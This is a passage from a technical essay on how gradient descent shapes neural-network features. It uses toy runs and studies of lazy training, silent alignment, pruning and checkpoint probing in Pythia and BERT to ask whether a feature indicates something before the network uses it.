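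The balance can also decide which adapts to the other, the feature or its use. Suppose that run 1 had started with a readout weight a of −0.1, so that a feature positively correlated with the lamp pushed the output the wrong way. The first step would have changed a to 0.02, which corrects the sign, but it would also have lowered the feature's correlation with F from 0.32 to 0.24. If a had started at −0.7 instead, the first step would have left it negative, at −0.46, but changed w1 from 0.2 to −0.199. The unit would have begun to turn into a detector of darkness, which pushes the output the right way when the readout weight is negative.

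Boursier and Flammarion derive a general version of this from the conservation law. If a unit's readout weight starts with a magnitude at least as large as the norm of its incoming weights (here √(w1² + w2²), or 0.63), the readout weight keeps its sign under gradient flow. To pass through zero, a² would have to drop below ‖w‖², which the law rules out. In such a unit, a random draw before training determines whether the feature raises or lowers the output, and whatever the feature comes to indicate has to fit that direction.

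### Where the law stops holding

Real training takes steps of finite size, and these break the law slightly. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, gives an exact formula for the change in each step of a model that includes the five-run example. Let D be ‖w‖² − a². In the example, his formula becomes

new D = (1 − 2η² × loss) × D + η² × w2².

The first term reduces the imbalance as long as there is any error, while the second increases it as long as the feature contains noise. In run 1, D starts at 0.39, dips to 0.386 and ends at 0.465. With infinitely small steps, D would have stayed at 0.39 and the readout weight would have ended at 0.908 instead of 0.891. This difference in outcome is small even though the step size of 0.5 is large.

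The type of unit matters more. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that layers built with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, have no such conserved quantity. Many current language models use a layer called SwiGLU, in which each unit has one set of incoming weights that computes a value and another that computes a gate, which scales the value up or down. The law holds between the unit's outgoing weights and the weights that compute the value, but it doesn't cover the weights that compute the gate. Training can therefore change when such a unit becomes active without any matching change in how strongly it affects the output. When Tran and colleagues trained image and language models, the quantities their theory predicts to be constant drifted, and they drifted further at larger step sizes.

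Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights a little at every step, modifies the law. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows how to convert a law for plain gradient flow into one for gradient flow with weight decay. For a single unit, the converted law means that the difference between the squared weights shrinks steadily towards zero, so weight decay pushes every unit towards the balanced case, whatever its starting weights.

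The choice of training method matters more, because it affects the update formulas themselves. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified version in which every weight moves by the same fixed amount, and the sign of its gradient determines only whether it moves up or down. They find no conserved quantity for this version in two-layer linear networks, except when each layer has a single weight.

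The simplified Adam also weakens the link between how much the output uses a feature and how fast training reshapes it. If the starting feature of run 1 has a readout weight of only 0.001, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 raises a by about 0.1 and w1 by 0.0005, so almost all of the first step is recruitment. The simplified Adam with a step size of 0.01 raises both by 0.01. A feature that the output barely uses therefore changes as fast as its readout weight does, unless that weight is exactly zero. The real Adam behaves like the simplified one on its first step, but less closely after that because it averages over past gradients.

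Adam can also make the outcome depend on how the features are distributed among the units. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The two networks in each pair computed the same function at the start but divided the work differently among their internal units. Plain gradient descent kept them equivalent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step. By the end, the combined weights that determine which parts of the input the network attends to differed by 56 per cent. The two networks had the same data and the same initial errors, so neither can explain the difference in their final weights.

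## How much can a network learn from indicators it already has?

Run 2 gained little from its frozen feature, but that network had only one unit. Ordinary networks start with thousands of random units. If these already carry information about the lamp, gradient descent may only need to find good readout weights for them, which would be recruitment on a large scale.

### What random weights already indicate

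A unit with random incoming weights adds up its inputs in random proportions. When the lamp in a photograph is lit, some points become brighter, and the unit's total changes unless the weights on those points cancel out. The same goes for the rat's position, the colour of the walls and anything else that alters the picture. So nearly every random unit depends to some degree on nearly every visible property.

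The dependence is usually weak. Suppose the input consists of 100 numbers, each independently +1 or −1, and F is one of them. A unit that adds them up with random, normally distributed weights typically has a correlation with F of about 0.1, positive or negative. The best of 1,000 such units would reach about a third, and fewer than one unit in 10³⁶ would reach 0.9, so there is almost no chance of finding a ready-made lamp detector among the 1,000.

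But a readout can combine units so that their irrelevant parts cancel. The best weighted sum of 50 of these units accounts for half the variation in F on average, and 100 of them are enough to recover F exactly. For example, suppose one unit is 0.2F + 0.6N, the feature that run 1 started with, and another is 0.2F − 0.6N. Each has a correlation of only 0.32 with the lamp, but their sum is 0.4F, so multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives F.

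Whether this counts as recruiting an existing indicator is debatable. If a direction in the network's activity counts as a feature, the sum of the two units indicated the lamp perfectly before training began. But nothing in the network had yet added them, so their sum had no effects of its own. A better description seems to be that training recruited two poor indicators, each because it correlated slightly with F, and that only the output, which combines them, is accurate.

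### Information that a readout cannot use

The single feature h = 0.2F + 0.6N also contains more information than run 2's linear readout extracted. When the lamp is lit, h is 0.8 or −0.4, depending on N, and when the lamp is dark, h is 0.4 or −0.8. These four values are all different, so the exact value of h shows whether the lamp is lit. But the linear readout could only multiply h by a number, and it reduced the loss by just a tenth. A cutoff does better, since calling the lamp lit whenever h exceeds 0.6 gives the right answer three times in four, and no other single cutoff beats that. The formula 7.8125h³ − 3.75h equals F for all four values of h.

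*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state may carry information about something without holding it in a usable format, and may hold it in a usable format without the system ever using it. The paper's example of the first case is the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to identify an object but need further processing by the brain before a linear readout could extract the object's identity. Usability also depends on the decoder, the paper notes, much as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. In a network, the decoder is whatever lies between the feature and the output. Several further layers might compute something like the cubic formula, but a single readout weight cannot.

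This distinction causes trouble for Dretske's strict definition of information. By that definition, h = −0.4 carries the information that the lamp is lit, since the probability of a lit lamp given that value is 1. In his 1981 book's terms, h carries this information in analog form, mixed with information about N. If that were enough for indication, very many random units would indicate the lamp before training, and the prior-indication reading would be much too easy to satisfy. A more useful version would require C to indicate F in a form that the path from C to M can use. Run 2's feature would then count as a weak indicator of the lamp, which fits how little the network could do with it.

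### Number detectors in untrained networks

Vision researchers have looked for ready-made indicators, most often of number, in networks with random weights, but this work began with a trained network. Nasr and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, then showed it 336 images of between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes. The images covered 16 numbers in three styles, which controlled for features such as total area and density, with seven images of each combination. The researchers counted a unit as number-selective if its response varied significantly with the number (p < 0.01) but not with the style or the combination of the two. Of the 37,632 units in the layer they examined, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) met this criterion.

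Kim and colleagues (2021) then found similar units in networks with random weights. They concluded that object training was not relevant to the first appearance of number selectivity, according to *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (Mistry, Strock and colleagues, 2023). *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports many such units in an untrained network, although their preferred numbers clustered at the extremes and their responses varied more than after training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) also found face-selective units in random networks and showed that this selectivity was enough for face-detection tasks.

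*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) seriously challenges the evidence for the number units. Zhang and Wu applied the same statistical test to an untrained network and found that 12.8 per cent of its units passed, more than in the network trained on objects. When they used more images, the share of number-selective units in the object-trained network fell to about 2 per cent with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. They concluded that the original result came from using too few images. In a network that they trained to classify number, 68.4 per cent of units passed, and about 60 per cent still did with 100 images per combination.

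Their results undermine the claim that these units respond to number alone, but the units may still carry information about number. A unit passes the test only if the style of the image has no significant effect, and with enough images even a tiny effect becomes significant. If the units' responses had nothing to do with number or style, about 1 per cent should pass by chance at any sample size, provided the test's assumptions hold. A fall to zero suggests that the units respond to style as well, just as h responds to both F and N.

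Later work supports this interpretation. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama tested trained networks on 16,000 images of everyday objects. In the network trained purely on number, 0.05 per cent of the final-layer units counted as number-selective, compared with 0.39 per cent in the network trained purely on objects. Yet the number-trained network could classify images by number, while the object-trained network performed poorly at this task. Brandes and colleagues suggest that information about number is spread across many units. If so, counting selective units is a poor way to measure how well a network can distinguish numbers of objects.

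The information a readout can extract from the whole population is more relevant to recruitment, and the evidence on this from untrained networks is mixed. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that deep networks with only basic spatial filters were already remarkably good at telling numbers of objects apart. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* tested networks on realistic scenes with varying kinds of objects and backgrounds. Networks trained on object recognition still encoded number, but untrained ones could not tell the numbers apart and appeared to encode simple image statistics.

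Even when a network has selective units, further training may not use them. Mistry and colleagues took a network trained on objects, found its number-selective units, and then trained all its layers to name the number of dots, from 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.1 per cent, near chance, to 99.6 per cent. In the top layer, only 2.9 per cent of the original selective units kept their preferred number, while about 80 per cent lost their selectivity and 17 per cent switched to a different number. Disconnecting the units that had kept their preference did no measurable harm, though this is less striking given that they made up only about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Disconnecting all the others reduced accuracy to 25 per cent. It is hard to say that this network recruited its existing number detectors, at least at the level of single units.

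### Lazy training

Training could change the features in Mistry and colleagues' network. Under some conditions, though, a network can learn a task while its features barely change, even when training can adjust every weight. Researchers call this "lazy" training, as opposed to "rich" training, which changes the features substantially. The theory goes back to Jacot and colleagues (2018) and Chizat and colleagues (2019).

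Lazy training is possible because many small changes can add up. Suppose a network has m hidden units, and its output is the sum of a_j × h_j divided by √m, with the features h_j and the weights a_j all roughly 1 in size. Dividing by √m keeps the starting output moderate, since the random contributions mostly cancel. To raise the output on an example by 1, training only has to shift each feature by 1/√m in the helpful direction, because m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 units, that is a shift of 0.01 per feature. If the network divides its output by m instead, each feature has to move by about 1, which is as much as its own size. Training at the same width can therefore be lazy or rich, depending on whether the output is divided by √m or by m.

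When the weights move so little, the effect of changing any one of them stays nearly constant. Let s_k(x) be the rate at which the output on input x rises with weight k, measured at the start. Then, to a good approximation,

output on x = starting output + sum over k of s_k(x) × (change in weight k).

The rates s_k(x) are fixed by the random starting weights, and training determines only how much of each to add. A gradient step on one example x′ with residual error e therefore changes the output on another input x by

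η × e × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = sum over k of s_k(x) × s_k(x′).

K, the neural tangent kernel of Jacot and colleagues, measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. It hardly changes in lazy training, so the starting weights largely determine how a correction on one photograph affects the output on another. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the network in this regime as behaving like a kernel machine, a method that predicts by comparing new cases with its training examples using a fixed measure of similarity.

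Chizat and colleagues found that a network doesn't have to be wide to train lazily. According to the summary in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), multiplying a network's output by a large number pushes it towards lazy training, and scaling the output down pushes it towards rich training. Run 1 becomes lazy if we keep the same starting weights, subtract the starting output so that training begins from zero, and multiply the result by 1,000. With small enough steps, gradient descent still reduces the loss to zero, but it moves the readout weight only from 0.1 to about 0.1005, w1 from 0.2 to 0.209 and w2 from 0.6 to 0.597. The feature's correlation with the lamp rises from 0.32 to 0.33, whereas in the original run 1 it rose to 1.

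The size of the starting weights, the scale of the readout and the learning rate also matter, according to *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026). The transition can be quite sharp. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied a single scale parameter and found that the features barely changed while the parameter was below a critical region. Above that region, they changed more and more steeply as it rose.

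Lazy training is the closest match in a neural network to Dretske's story about the rat. Random initialization determines what each unit responds to, and training then determines how the network uses that response. The match is best when the trainer freezes the incoming weights and starts the readout at zero. Each feature's correlation with the lamp is then fixed before the feature affects the output, so the network can satisfy even the prior-indication reading.

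The match is looser if all the weights are free to change. In the lazy version of run 1, the change in the readout weight supplies only about a tenth of the output's final sensitivity to the lamp. The rest comes from a small change in w1, which lets slightly more of F into the feature. The feature as a whole hardly changes, but the factor of 1,000 magnifies the effect of this small change. Anyone who calls this recruitment would have to say that the network recruited the input F itself, through a connection that already existed.

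### Where fixed features run out

The earlier example with 100 inputs was easy because F was one of the inputs, so a weighted sum of 100 linear units could recover it. Other targets are much harder for fixed features. One is the output of a single ReLU unit whose inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that random features cannot learn this target unless the number of units, or the size of their weights, grows exponentially with d. Gradient-based methods that can change the features can learn it.

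The geometry of high-dimensional spaces suggests why. The target's output bends where the unit's total passes zero, along one particular direction in the input. When d is large, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to that one, so the random units bend in the wrong places. It takes a great many of them to approximate the target's bend, whereas a single unit could reproduce it exactly if training turned its incoming weights to the right direction.

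This result covers one kind of target and one kind of input, so it doesn't show that random features are useless. Yehudai and Shamir also used them to prove that one-hidden-layer networks can learn low-degree polynomials. Photographs have far more regularities than independent random numbers do, so random features may work better on them. But the result does mean that recruitment from a random starting stock cannot explain everything that gradient descent learns, even when the target is as simple as a single unit.

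Fixed features can also fail on new cases after fitting the training examples. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared lazy and rich networks on a version of exclusive-or, the task of detecting when exactly one of two conditions holds. Training left out one region of possible inputs. The lazy networks kept random, high-dimensional responses to every input, while the rich ones learned to ignore the inputs that didn't matter. Only the rich networks gave correct answers in the omitted region.

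### Learning by choosing connections

A different kind of experiment seems to give existing structure a much larger role. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, built image classifiers without changing any weight from its random starting value. Their method scores every connection and uses only the highest-scoring ones in each layer. A connection's score rises when the signal it carries would push the receiving unit in the direction that reduces the loss. This rule resembles the formula for a readout weight, but applies to every connection in the network. The method also updates the scores of unused connections, so they can return later.

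A subnetwork containing 30 per cent of the weights in a large random network, Wide ResNet-50, correctly classified 73.3 per cent of the images on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. The subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million. Conventional training of the whole Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1 per cent. The best subnetwork result came from random weights that all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign, while normally distributed weights gave 67.95 per cent.

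The method can construct detectors as well as find ones the random network already contained, because removing a connection can change what a unit responds to. In h = 0.2F + 0.6N, cutting the connection from N leaves 0.2F, which raises the feature's correlation with the lamp from 0.32 to 1 without changing any weight. The method also has many subnetworks to choose from, since there are roughly 2 to the power of 60 million ways to keep 30 per cent of the connections in Wide ResNet-50. A good subnetwork existed among them before the search, but only as a possible selection of connections.

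In *Slot Machines* (2021), training chooses each connection's weight from a short list of fixed random numbers. With two options per connection, a small network reached 97.0 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, and with eight it reached 98.2 per cent. On a set of small photographs, a network with eight options per connection did better than the same network trained in the ordinary way. As the lists get longer, choosing from them becomes harder to distinguish from adjusting the weights directly. So knowing that a method only selects among random values doesn't tell us whether it builds new features.

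Removing whole units is closer to recruitment, because in a network with one hidden layer, each remaining unit keeps all its incoming weights and responds exactly as before. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that this kind of pruning is equivalent in power to learning with random features, as long as the random network may be larger by a polynomial factor. Pruning units therefore cannot efficiently approximate a single ReLU unit, a limitation Yehudai and Shamir found for random features. Pruning individual connections does not have that limitation. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) adds that if the readout weights of the remaining units could be refitted, pruning units would amount to choosing some random features and learning how to combine them.

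Pruning connections is more powerful than pruning whole units because it can change what a unit responds to. In a deep network, this difference is less clear, because removing a unit from an early layer also removes an input to later units, which may then respond to something new.

### How lazily do large networks train?

Today's large networks are very wide, but they need not be lazy, as the calculation with 10,000 units shows. Width makes a network lazy only if each unit's share of the output shrinks slowly enough as units are added, and engineers can choose a scaling that keeps the features changing during training at any width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes wide networks that train richly, with groups of units specialising in different features of the data.

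*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) treats its own results with caution because they come from a model with fixed random features, whereas real networks train richly. It also mentions some indirect evidence from Muon, a training method that corrects for gradient descent's tendency to learn some patterns much faster than others. Muon had a substantial advantage in models of moderate size but a smaller one at 1.2 billion parameters. Feature learning may increasingly make the same correction in larger models, but this is rather speculative, and better tuning of the competing methods could also have narrowed the gap.

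A single training run can also change from one regime to the other. Grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones, may be an example. In one interpretation, described in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, the network first learns lazily, using features close to its random starting ones, and later begins to change them. Researchers can check for this change by computing the neural tangent kernel at different points in training, since it stays close to its starting value only while training is lazy.

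## When training builds a feature, does it indicate before it is used?

When training is rich, a network's features change. A feature could come to indicate the lamp long before it has much effect on the output, or long after, or the two could develop together. In run 1, the feature's tuning and its readout weight improved together, but that network had one hidden unit and fairly large starting weights. Researchers can check the order in bigger networks by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training.

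### Dating indication and use

Researchers train a probe at each checkpoint to find out when a state starts to indicate a property. A probe is a small separate model that predicts the property from the network's internal activity. To find out when the network starts to use the state, they alter it at each checkpoint, for example by setting it to zero or giving it the value it has on a different input, and measure how the output changes. If the probe starts to succeed long before the alterations start to change the output, the state indicated the property before the network used it.

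Setting the feature to zero at the start of run 4 would change the output, although the feature indicates nothing about the lamp at that point. It would also lower the loss from 0.502 to 0.5. A curve that measures the feature's use therefore has to show how much the feature helps, as well as whether it affects the output.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. A probe would do equally well on the starting features of runs 1 and 3, because they are identical, but in run 3 the readout weight is zero. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models, and adds that a state that seems to look ahead may hold information that helps with the current prediction. A successful probe also does not show that training put the information there. Random features already carry a good deal of it, so researchers also need to probe the untrained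 network. Probing accuracy can also saturate. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that many layers of the language model OLMo-3 7B reach an accuracy of about 1 by the middle of training, so the probe can no longer reliably identify the most informative layer.

Altering a state to test whether it is used can miss real use. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a small transformer with eight attention heads in its second layer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from other positions in the input to the present one. Removing any single head other than the strongest made almost no difference, and removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about 1 per cent. Yet the strongest head reached 98 per cent accuracy with the other seven removed, so it was doing useful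 work that the others could take over.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network relies on a state because it fails when they alter that state. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, warn that the network may fail because the altered activity is unlike anything it met in training, even if it never relied on the state. They also point out that removing a component from a finished network can't show whether the network needed it to learn, which researchers can test only by intervening during training.

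The date of use also depends on the score. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the correct answer passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 per cent. A probe's accuracy could easily rise between those two dates, and whether the feature seemed to indicate before it was used would then depend on which score the researcher chose.

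### Silent alignment

The clearest theoretical case for indication coming first concerns networks that start with very small weights. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, show that the features of such a network can align with the task while the loss barely changes, which they call silent alignment.

Dividing the starting weights of run 1 by 100 produces the effect. The readout weight a is then 0.001, the weight on the lamp, w1, is 0.002 and the weight on the noise, w2, is 0.006. The output is so close to zero that the residual error is almost exactly F, and with a step size of 0.5 the updates reduce to

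change in a ≈ 0.5 × w1

change in w1 ≈ 0.5 × a

change in w2 ≈ 0.

The weights a and w1 make each other grow, while w2 does not change. After six steps, w1 is 0.017 and the feature's correlation with the lamp has risen from 0.32 to 0.94, but the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%. The loss takes 15 steps to halve.

The readout weight grows seventeenfold during those six steps, but it starts so small that it reaches less than 2 per cent of its final value. The feature therefore gains nearly all of its control over the output after it has become a good indicator. From the first step, however, its tuning depended on the little control it had.

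For two-layer linear networks, Atanasov and colleagues derive how long each phase takes. Alignment takes about 1/s, where s is the strength of the relation to be learned. The loss starts to fall at about (1/s) × log(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the fall in the loss but not the alignment. In deeper networks, smaller starting weights delay both, although the two phases can still be well separated.

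Atanasov and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. Throughout training, they compared the network's neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, with the correct answers. The kernel had aligned with the answers by about time 50, but the loss only began to fall at about time 300. The kernel is an indirect measure of what features indicate because it also depends on the readout weights. In a two-layer linear network, however, the readout weights add only a term that treats all input directions alike, so any alignment with the task must come from the features.

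These results rely on whitened data, meaning that the experimenters first transformed the inputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. F and N in the five runs already meet this condition. Suppose the rat usually faces one way when the lamp is lit, so that F and N have a correlation of 0.6. N now helps to predict the early error, and the feature at first turns towards F + 0.6N. This combination indicates the lamp well, with a correlation of 0.94, but the network can remove N only once the output is large enough for N to cause errors, which is when the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues found that unwhitened data weakens silent alignment for this sort of reason. Ordinary photographs and text are far from white, so some tuning in real networks probably happens while the features are already in use.

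### Units that wait their turn

Networks with many units and small starting weights often learn in stages, with long plateaus in the loss between sudden drops. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues explain the plateaus by dividing the units into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. The residual error depends almost entirely on the active units, so each dormant unit adapts to an error it is too weak to change, independently of the other dormant units.

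They define a unit's utility as the average of the residual error times the unit's contribution to the output, after rescaling the unit's weights to a total size of 1:

U = average of (e × a × φ(w·x)).

Gradient flow turns the unit's weights in the direction that raises U. If the unit is linear or uses ReLU, the size of its weights also grows at a rate of 2U times their current size. A unit of size 0.001 can turn a long way while its size changes by only a few thousandths. It becomes active when its size reaches about 1, which happens once 2U, summed over time, equals log(1/s), where s is its starting size. When the first unit becomes active, the active units adjust together and the loss drops. The remaining dormant units then turn towards the error that is left.

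The utility includes the readout weight, a, so a perfectly tuned unit has no utility yet if a is zero. The theory describes a feature that becomes well tuned while its connection to the output is too weak to matter, as in the scaled-down run 1.

The theory assumes two layers, squared error, infinitely small training steps and units that output zero when their total input is zero. Kunin and colleagues prove only for diagonal linear networks that the theory matches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero. Each unit in these networks reads a single input number, so training can change the unit's strength and sign but not which input it responds to, and the proof doesn't cover the tuning that matters here. For other networks, the support comes from calculation and experiment. For example, the theory correctly predicts the order in which wave-like features of different frequencies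 appear in networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces).

### What a language model encodes and what it says

Much of the evidence from language models comes from Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from the whole of training, which lasted 143,000 steps. The last layer of such a model turns the input so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The readout has a row of weights w for each word in the vocabulary, and the word's score is h·w. Between two checkpoints,

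change in score = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

These three terms correspond to the three shares in the first step of run 1: one from the feature, one from the readout and one from both changing together. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation to argue that a model's answers alone can't show whether its hidden states or its readout improved.

He and colleagues tested whether Pythia models choose "are" over "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By training step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The probe was tested on nouns that were not in its training data, and a probe given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance. They also decoded the same hidden states with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints,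 and the best of these was at chance too. The information seems to have been in a direction that none of those readouts used to tell "is" from "are".

To test whether the speed of the readout matters, He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million weights and changed only the readout's learning rate. They compared how well a probe and the model itself predicted how common the next word was. The gap closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the other runs. The final losses were nearly the same. They trained each model only once, and a faster readout also changes how the hidden states develop, but the result suggests that how long a feature indicates before it is used depends partly on a setting that engineers choose.

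How far indication precedes use also depends on the difficulty of the task. In Billa's transformers, which had between 405,000 and 151 million weights, probes could extract correct answers from the hidden states well before the models could give them on hard tasks such as multiplication, which the smallest model took 6,900 steps to learn at medium difficulty. On easy tasks such as copying, which the same model learned in 700 steps, there was no detectable gap. A short gap could have gone unnoticed between checkpoints, so the results on easy tasks don't show that indication and use began together.

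In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) makes the stronger claim that internal states become readable long before they have any causal effect. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each. From step 1,000 on, the probes scored at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the hidden state along the direction that the probe used had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the five detectable effects were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps.

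This shows that the best direction for reading a property need not be a good one for changing behaviour, but it is weak evidence about timing. The largest model answered well by the end of training, with a score of 0.909, so it must have been using the relevant information in some form, yet the push had no detectable effect. If the test misses use in the finished model, it can't show when use began. Since the first checkpoint was step 1,000, the experiment also can't show when the information appeared. Xun found that one public set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical weights under different step numbers, which is a practical hazard for all such work.

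Replacing a whole state with one from another input is a broader test than pushing it in a single direction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) ran this test on prompts that describe an event and give its starting year, which the model should follow with a later year. The experimenters replaced the internal activity at the starting year with activity from a prompt that gave a different year. In fully trained Pythia models of three sizes, this lowered the answer score by 0.67 to 0.74. At step 1,000, the same replacement raised the score, by 0.08 in the smallest model and 0.32 in the largest. The year state was already influencing the output by then, but in a way that hurt the answer. This resembles the variant of run 1 in which the readout weight starts out negative.

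### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied a different kind of internal structure in BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured how often the best head for each relation picked out the right word. Over three training runs, this syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

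They also trained models with a penalty for syntactic attention, which is strong attention to grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 0.67 on the BLiMP grammar test, compared with 0.74 for ordinary models and 0.5 for guessing, and they never showed the sharp improvement. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training left the BLiMP score at 0.74 and made the models worse at filling in missing words. When the penalty applied only for the first 3,000 steps, the models did at least as well as ordinary ones on both measures. Syntactic attention seems to matter for grammar, though not at the start of training. The models penalised throughout lacked it both during training and during the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helps models learn grammar, answer the test questions, or both.

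The loss started to fall steeply just as syntactic attention appeared, so the models were probably already using that attention to predict missing words, the task they were training on. They succeeded on a harder grammatical test only later, but that delay doesn't show that indication came before use. For word prediction, the output that shaped these heads, the evidence fits structure and use developing together.

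### Clamping an induction circuit

An induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the input. Given "A 0 B 1 A", it finds the earlier A and copies the 0 that followed it. In the simplest version, a head in one layer passes each item's identity to the next position, so the position holding 0 also holds information about A. A head in the next layer matches the current A with that information and copies the 0. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences like this, with drawn characters in place of letters and labels assigned at random in each sequence. The models first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent.

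To find out which parts of the circuit delayed the rest, Singh and colleagues clamped some of them, fixing their activity in its finished form from the start of training while everything else learned. With a perfect first layer, the rapid improvement took about 75,000 iterations instead of about 200,000. With the whole matching operation clamped, the network learned to copy smoothly, with no plateau. With only copying clamped, a short plateau remained, and it almost disappeared when they also clamped the first layer. They concluded that the first layer, the matching and the copying depend on one another, and that the change is abrupt because they develop together.

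A toy model in the same paper shows why. Suppose the output depends on a product a × b × c, and training has to find all three numbers. By the chain rule, the update to a contains b × c as a factor, much as the update to a feature's incoming weights contains its readout weight. If all three numbers start small, each slows the training of the others. If b and c are instead fixed at their final values, a changes smoothly during training.

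Neither indication nor use clearly comes first in this circuit. The trace of the previous item is of little use until a later head can match it, and until a later head uses it, there is little error signal to strengthen it. The data can affect which part is delayed, though, since increasing the number of characters slowed the matching, while increasing the number of labels slowed the copying.

### Following features through pretraining

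Unlike probes and clamps, a crosscoder doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It breaks the activity of several checkpoints down into a common set of features. Each feature has a single activity value for a given input but a separate direction vector at each checkpoint. If the vector is very short at a checkpoint, the feature is more or less absent there. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

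Researchers studying Pythia found that some features existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered early in training, and then gradually faded. Others mostly began to form at about step 1,000. Around then, most features also turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. Few of the features present before training seem to have survived in their original form to be recruited.

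In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous word appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This looks quite different from Singh and colleagues' result, where the corresponding parts delayed each other. The difference is probably because the previous word in ordinary text helps to predict the next one even without an induction circuit, so these features could be useful early in training. In the artificial task, they had little use on their own.

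A crosscoder gives each feature the same activity value at every checkpoint, so it can show a feature growing, fading or changing direction, but not gradually changing what it responds to. A unit like the one in run 4, which turns from a noise detector into a lamp detector, would probably show up as one feature fading and another growing. The length of a feature's direction measures its presence in the network, not its use.

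Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also estimate each feature's use at each checkpoint, by estimating how much setting the feature to zero would hurt the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. They then calculate each checkpoint's share of the feature's total importance. In Pythia-1B, the checkpoints came after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. A detector of plural nouns for people had 2 per cent of its importance at the earliest checkpoint, 68 per cent at the middle one and 30 per cent at the last. For a detector of prepositions, the shares were 0, 1 and 99 per cent.

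The model was already more than 90% accurate on this kind of grammar after 4 billion tokens, so it kept changing the features behind its answers long after the answers had settled. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their estimates come from gradients and don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. Each comparison also covers only two or three checkpoints, too few to show whether a feature appeared before it became important.

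### Which comes first?

The update formula for incoming weights leads us to expect that training won't build a feature that has no effect on the output, and none of this evidence shows it doing so. When Pythia's hidden states came to encode subject number, some output must already have depended on them. They may have slightly shifted the scores for "is" and "are" without changing which was higher. Or they may have affected the probabilities of other words that depend on whether the subject is plural.

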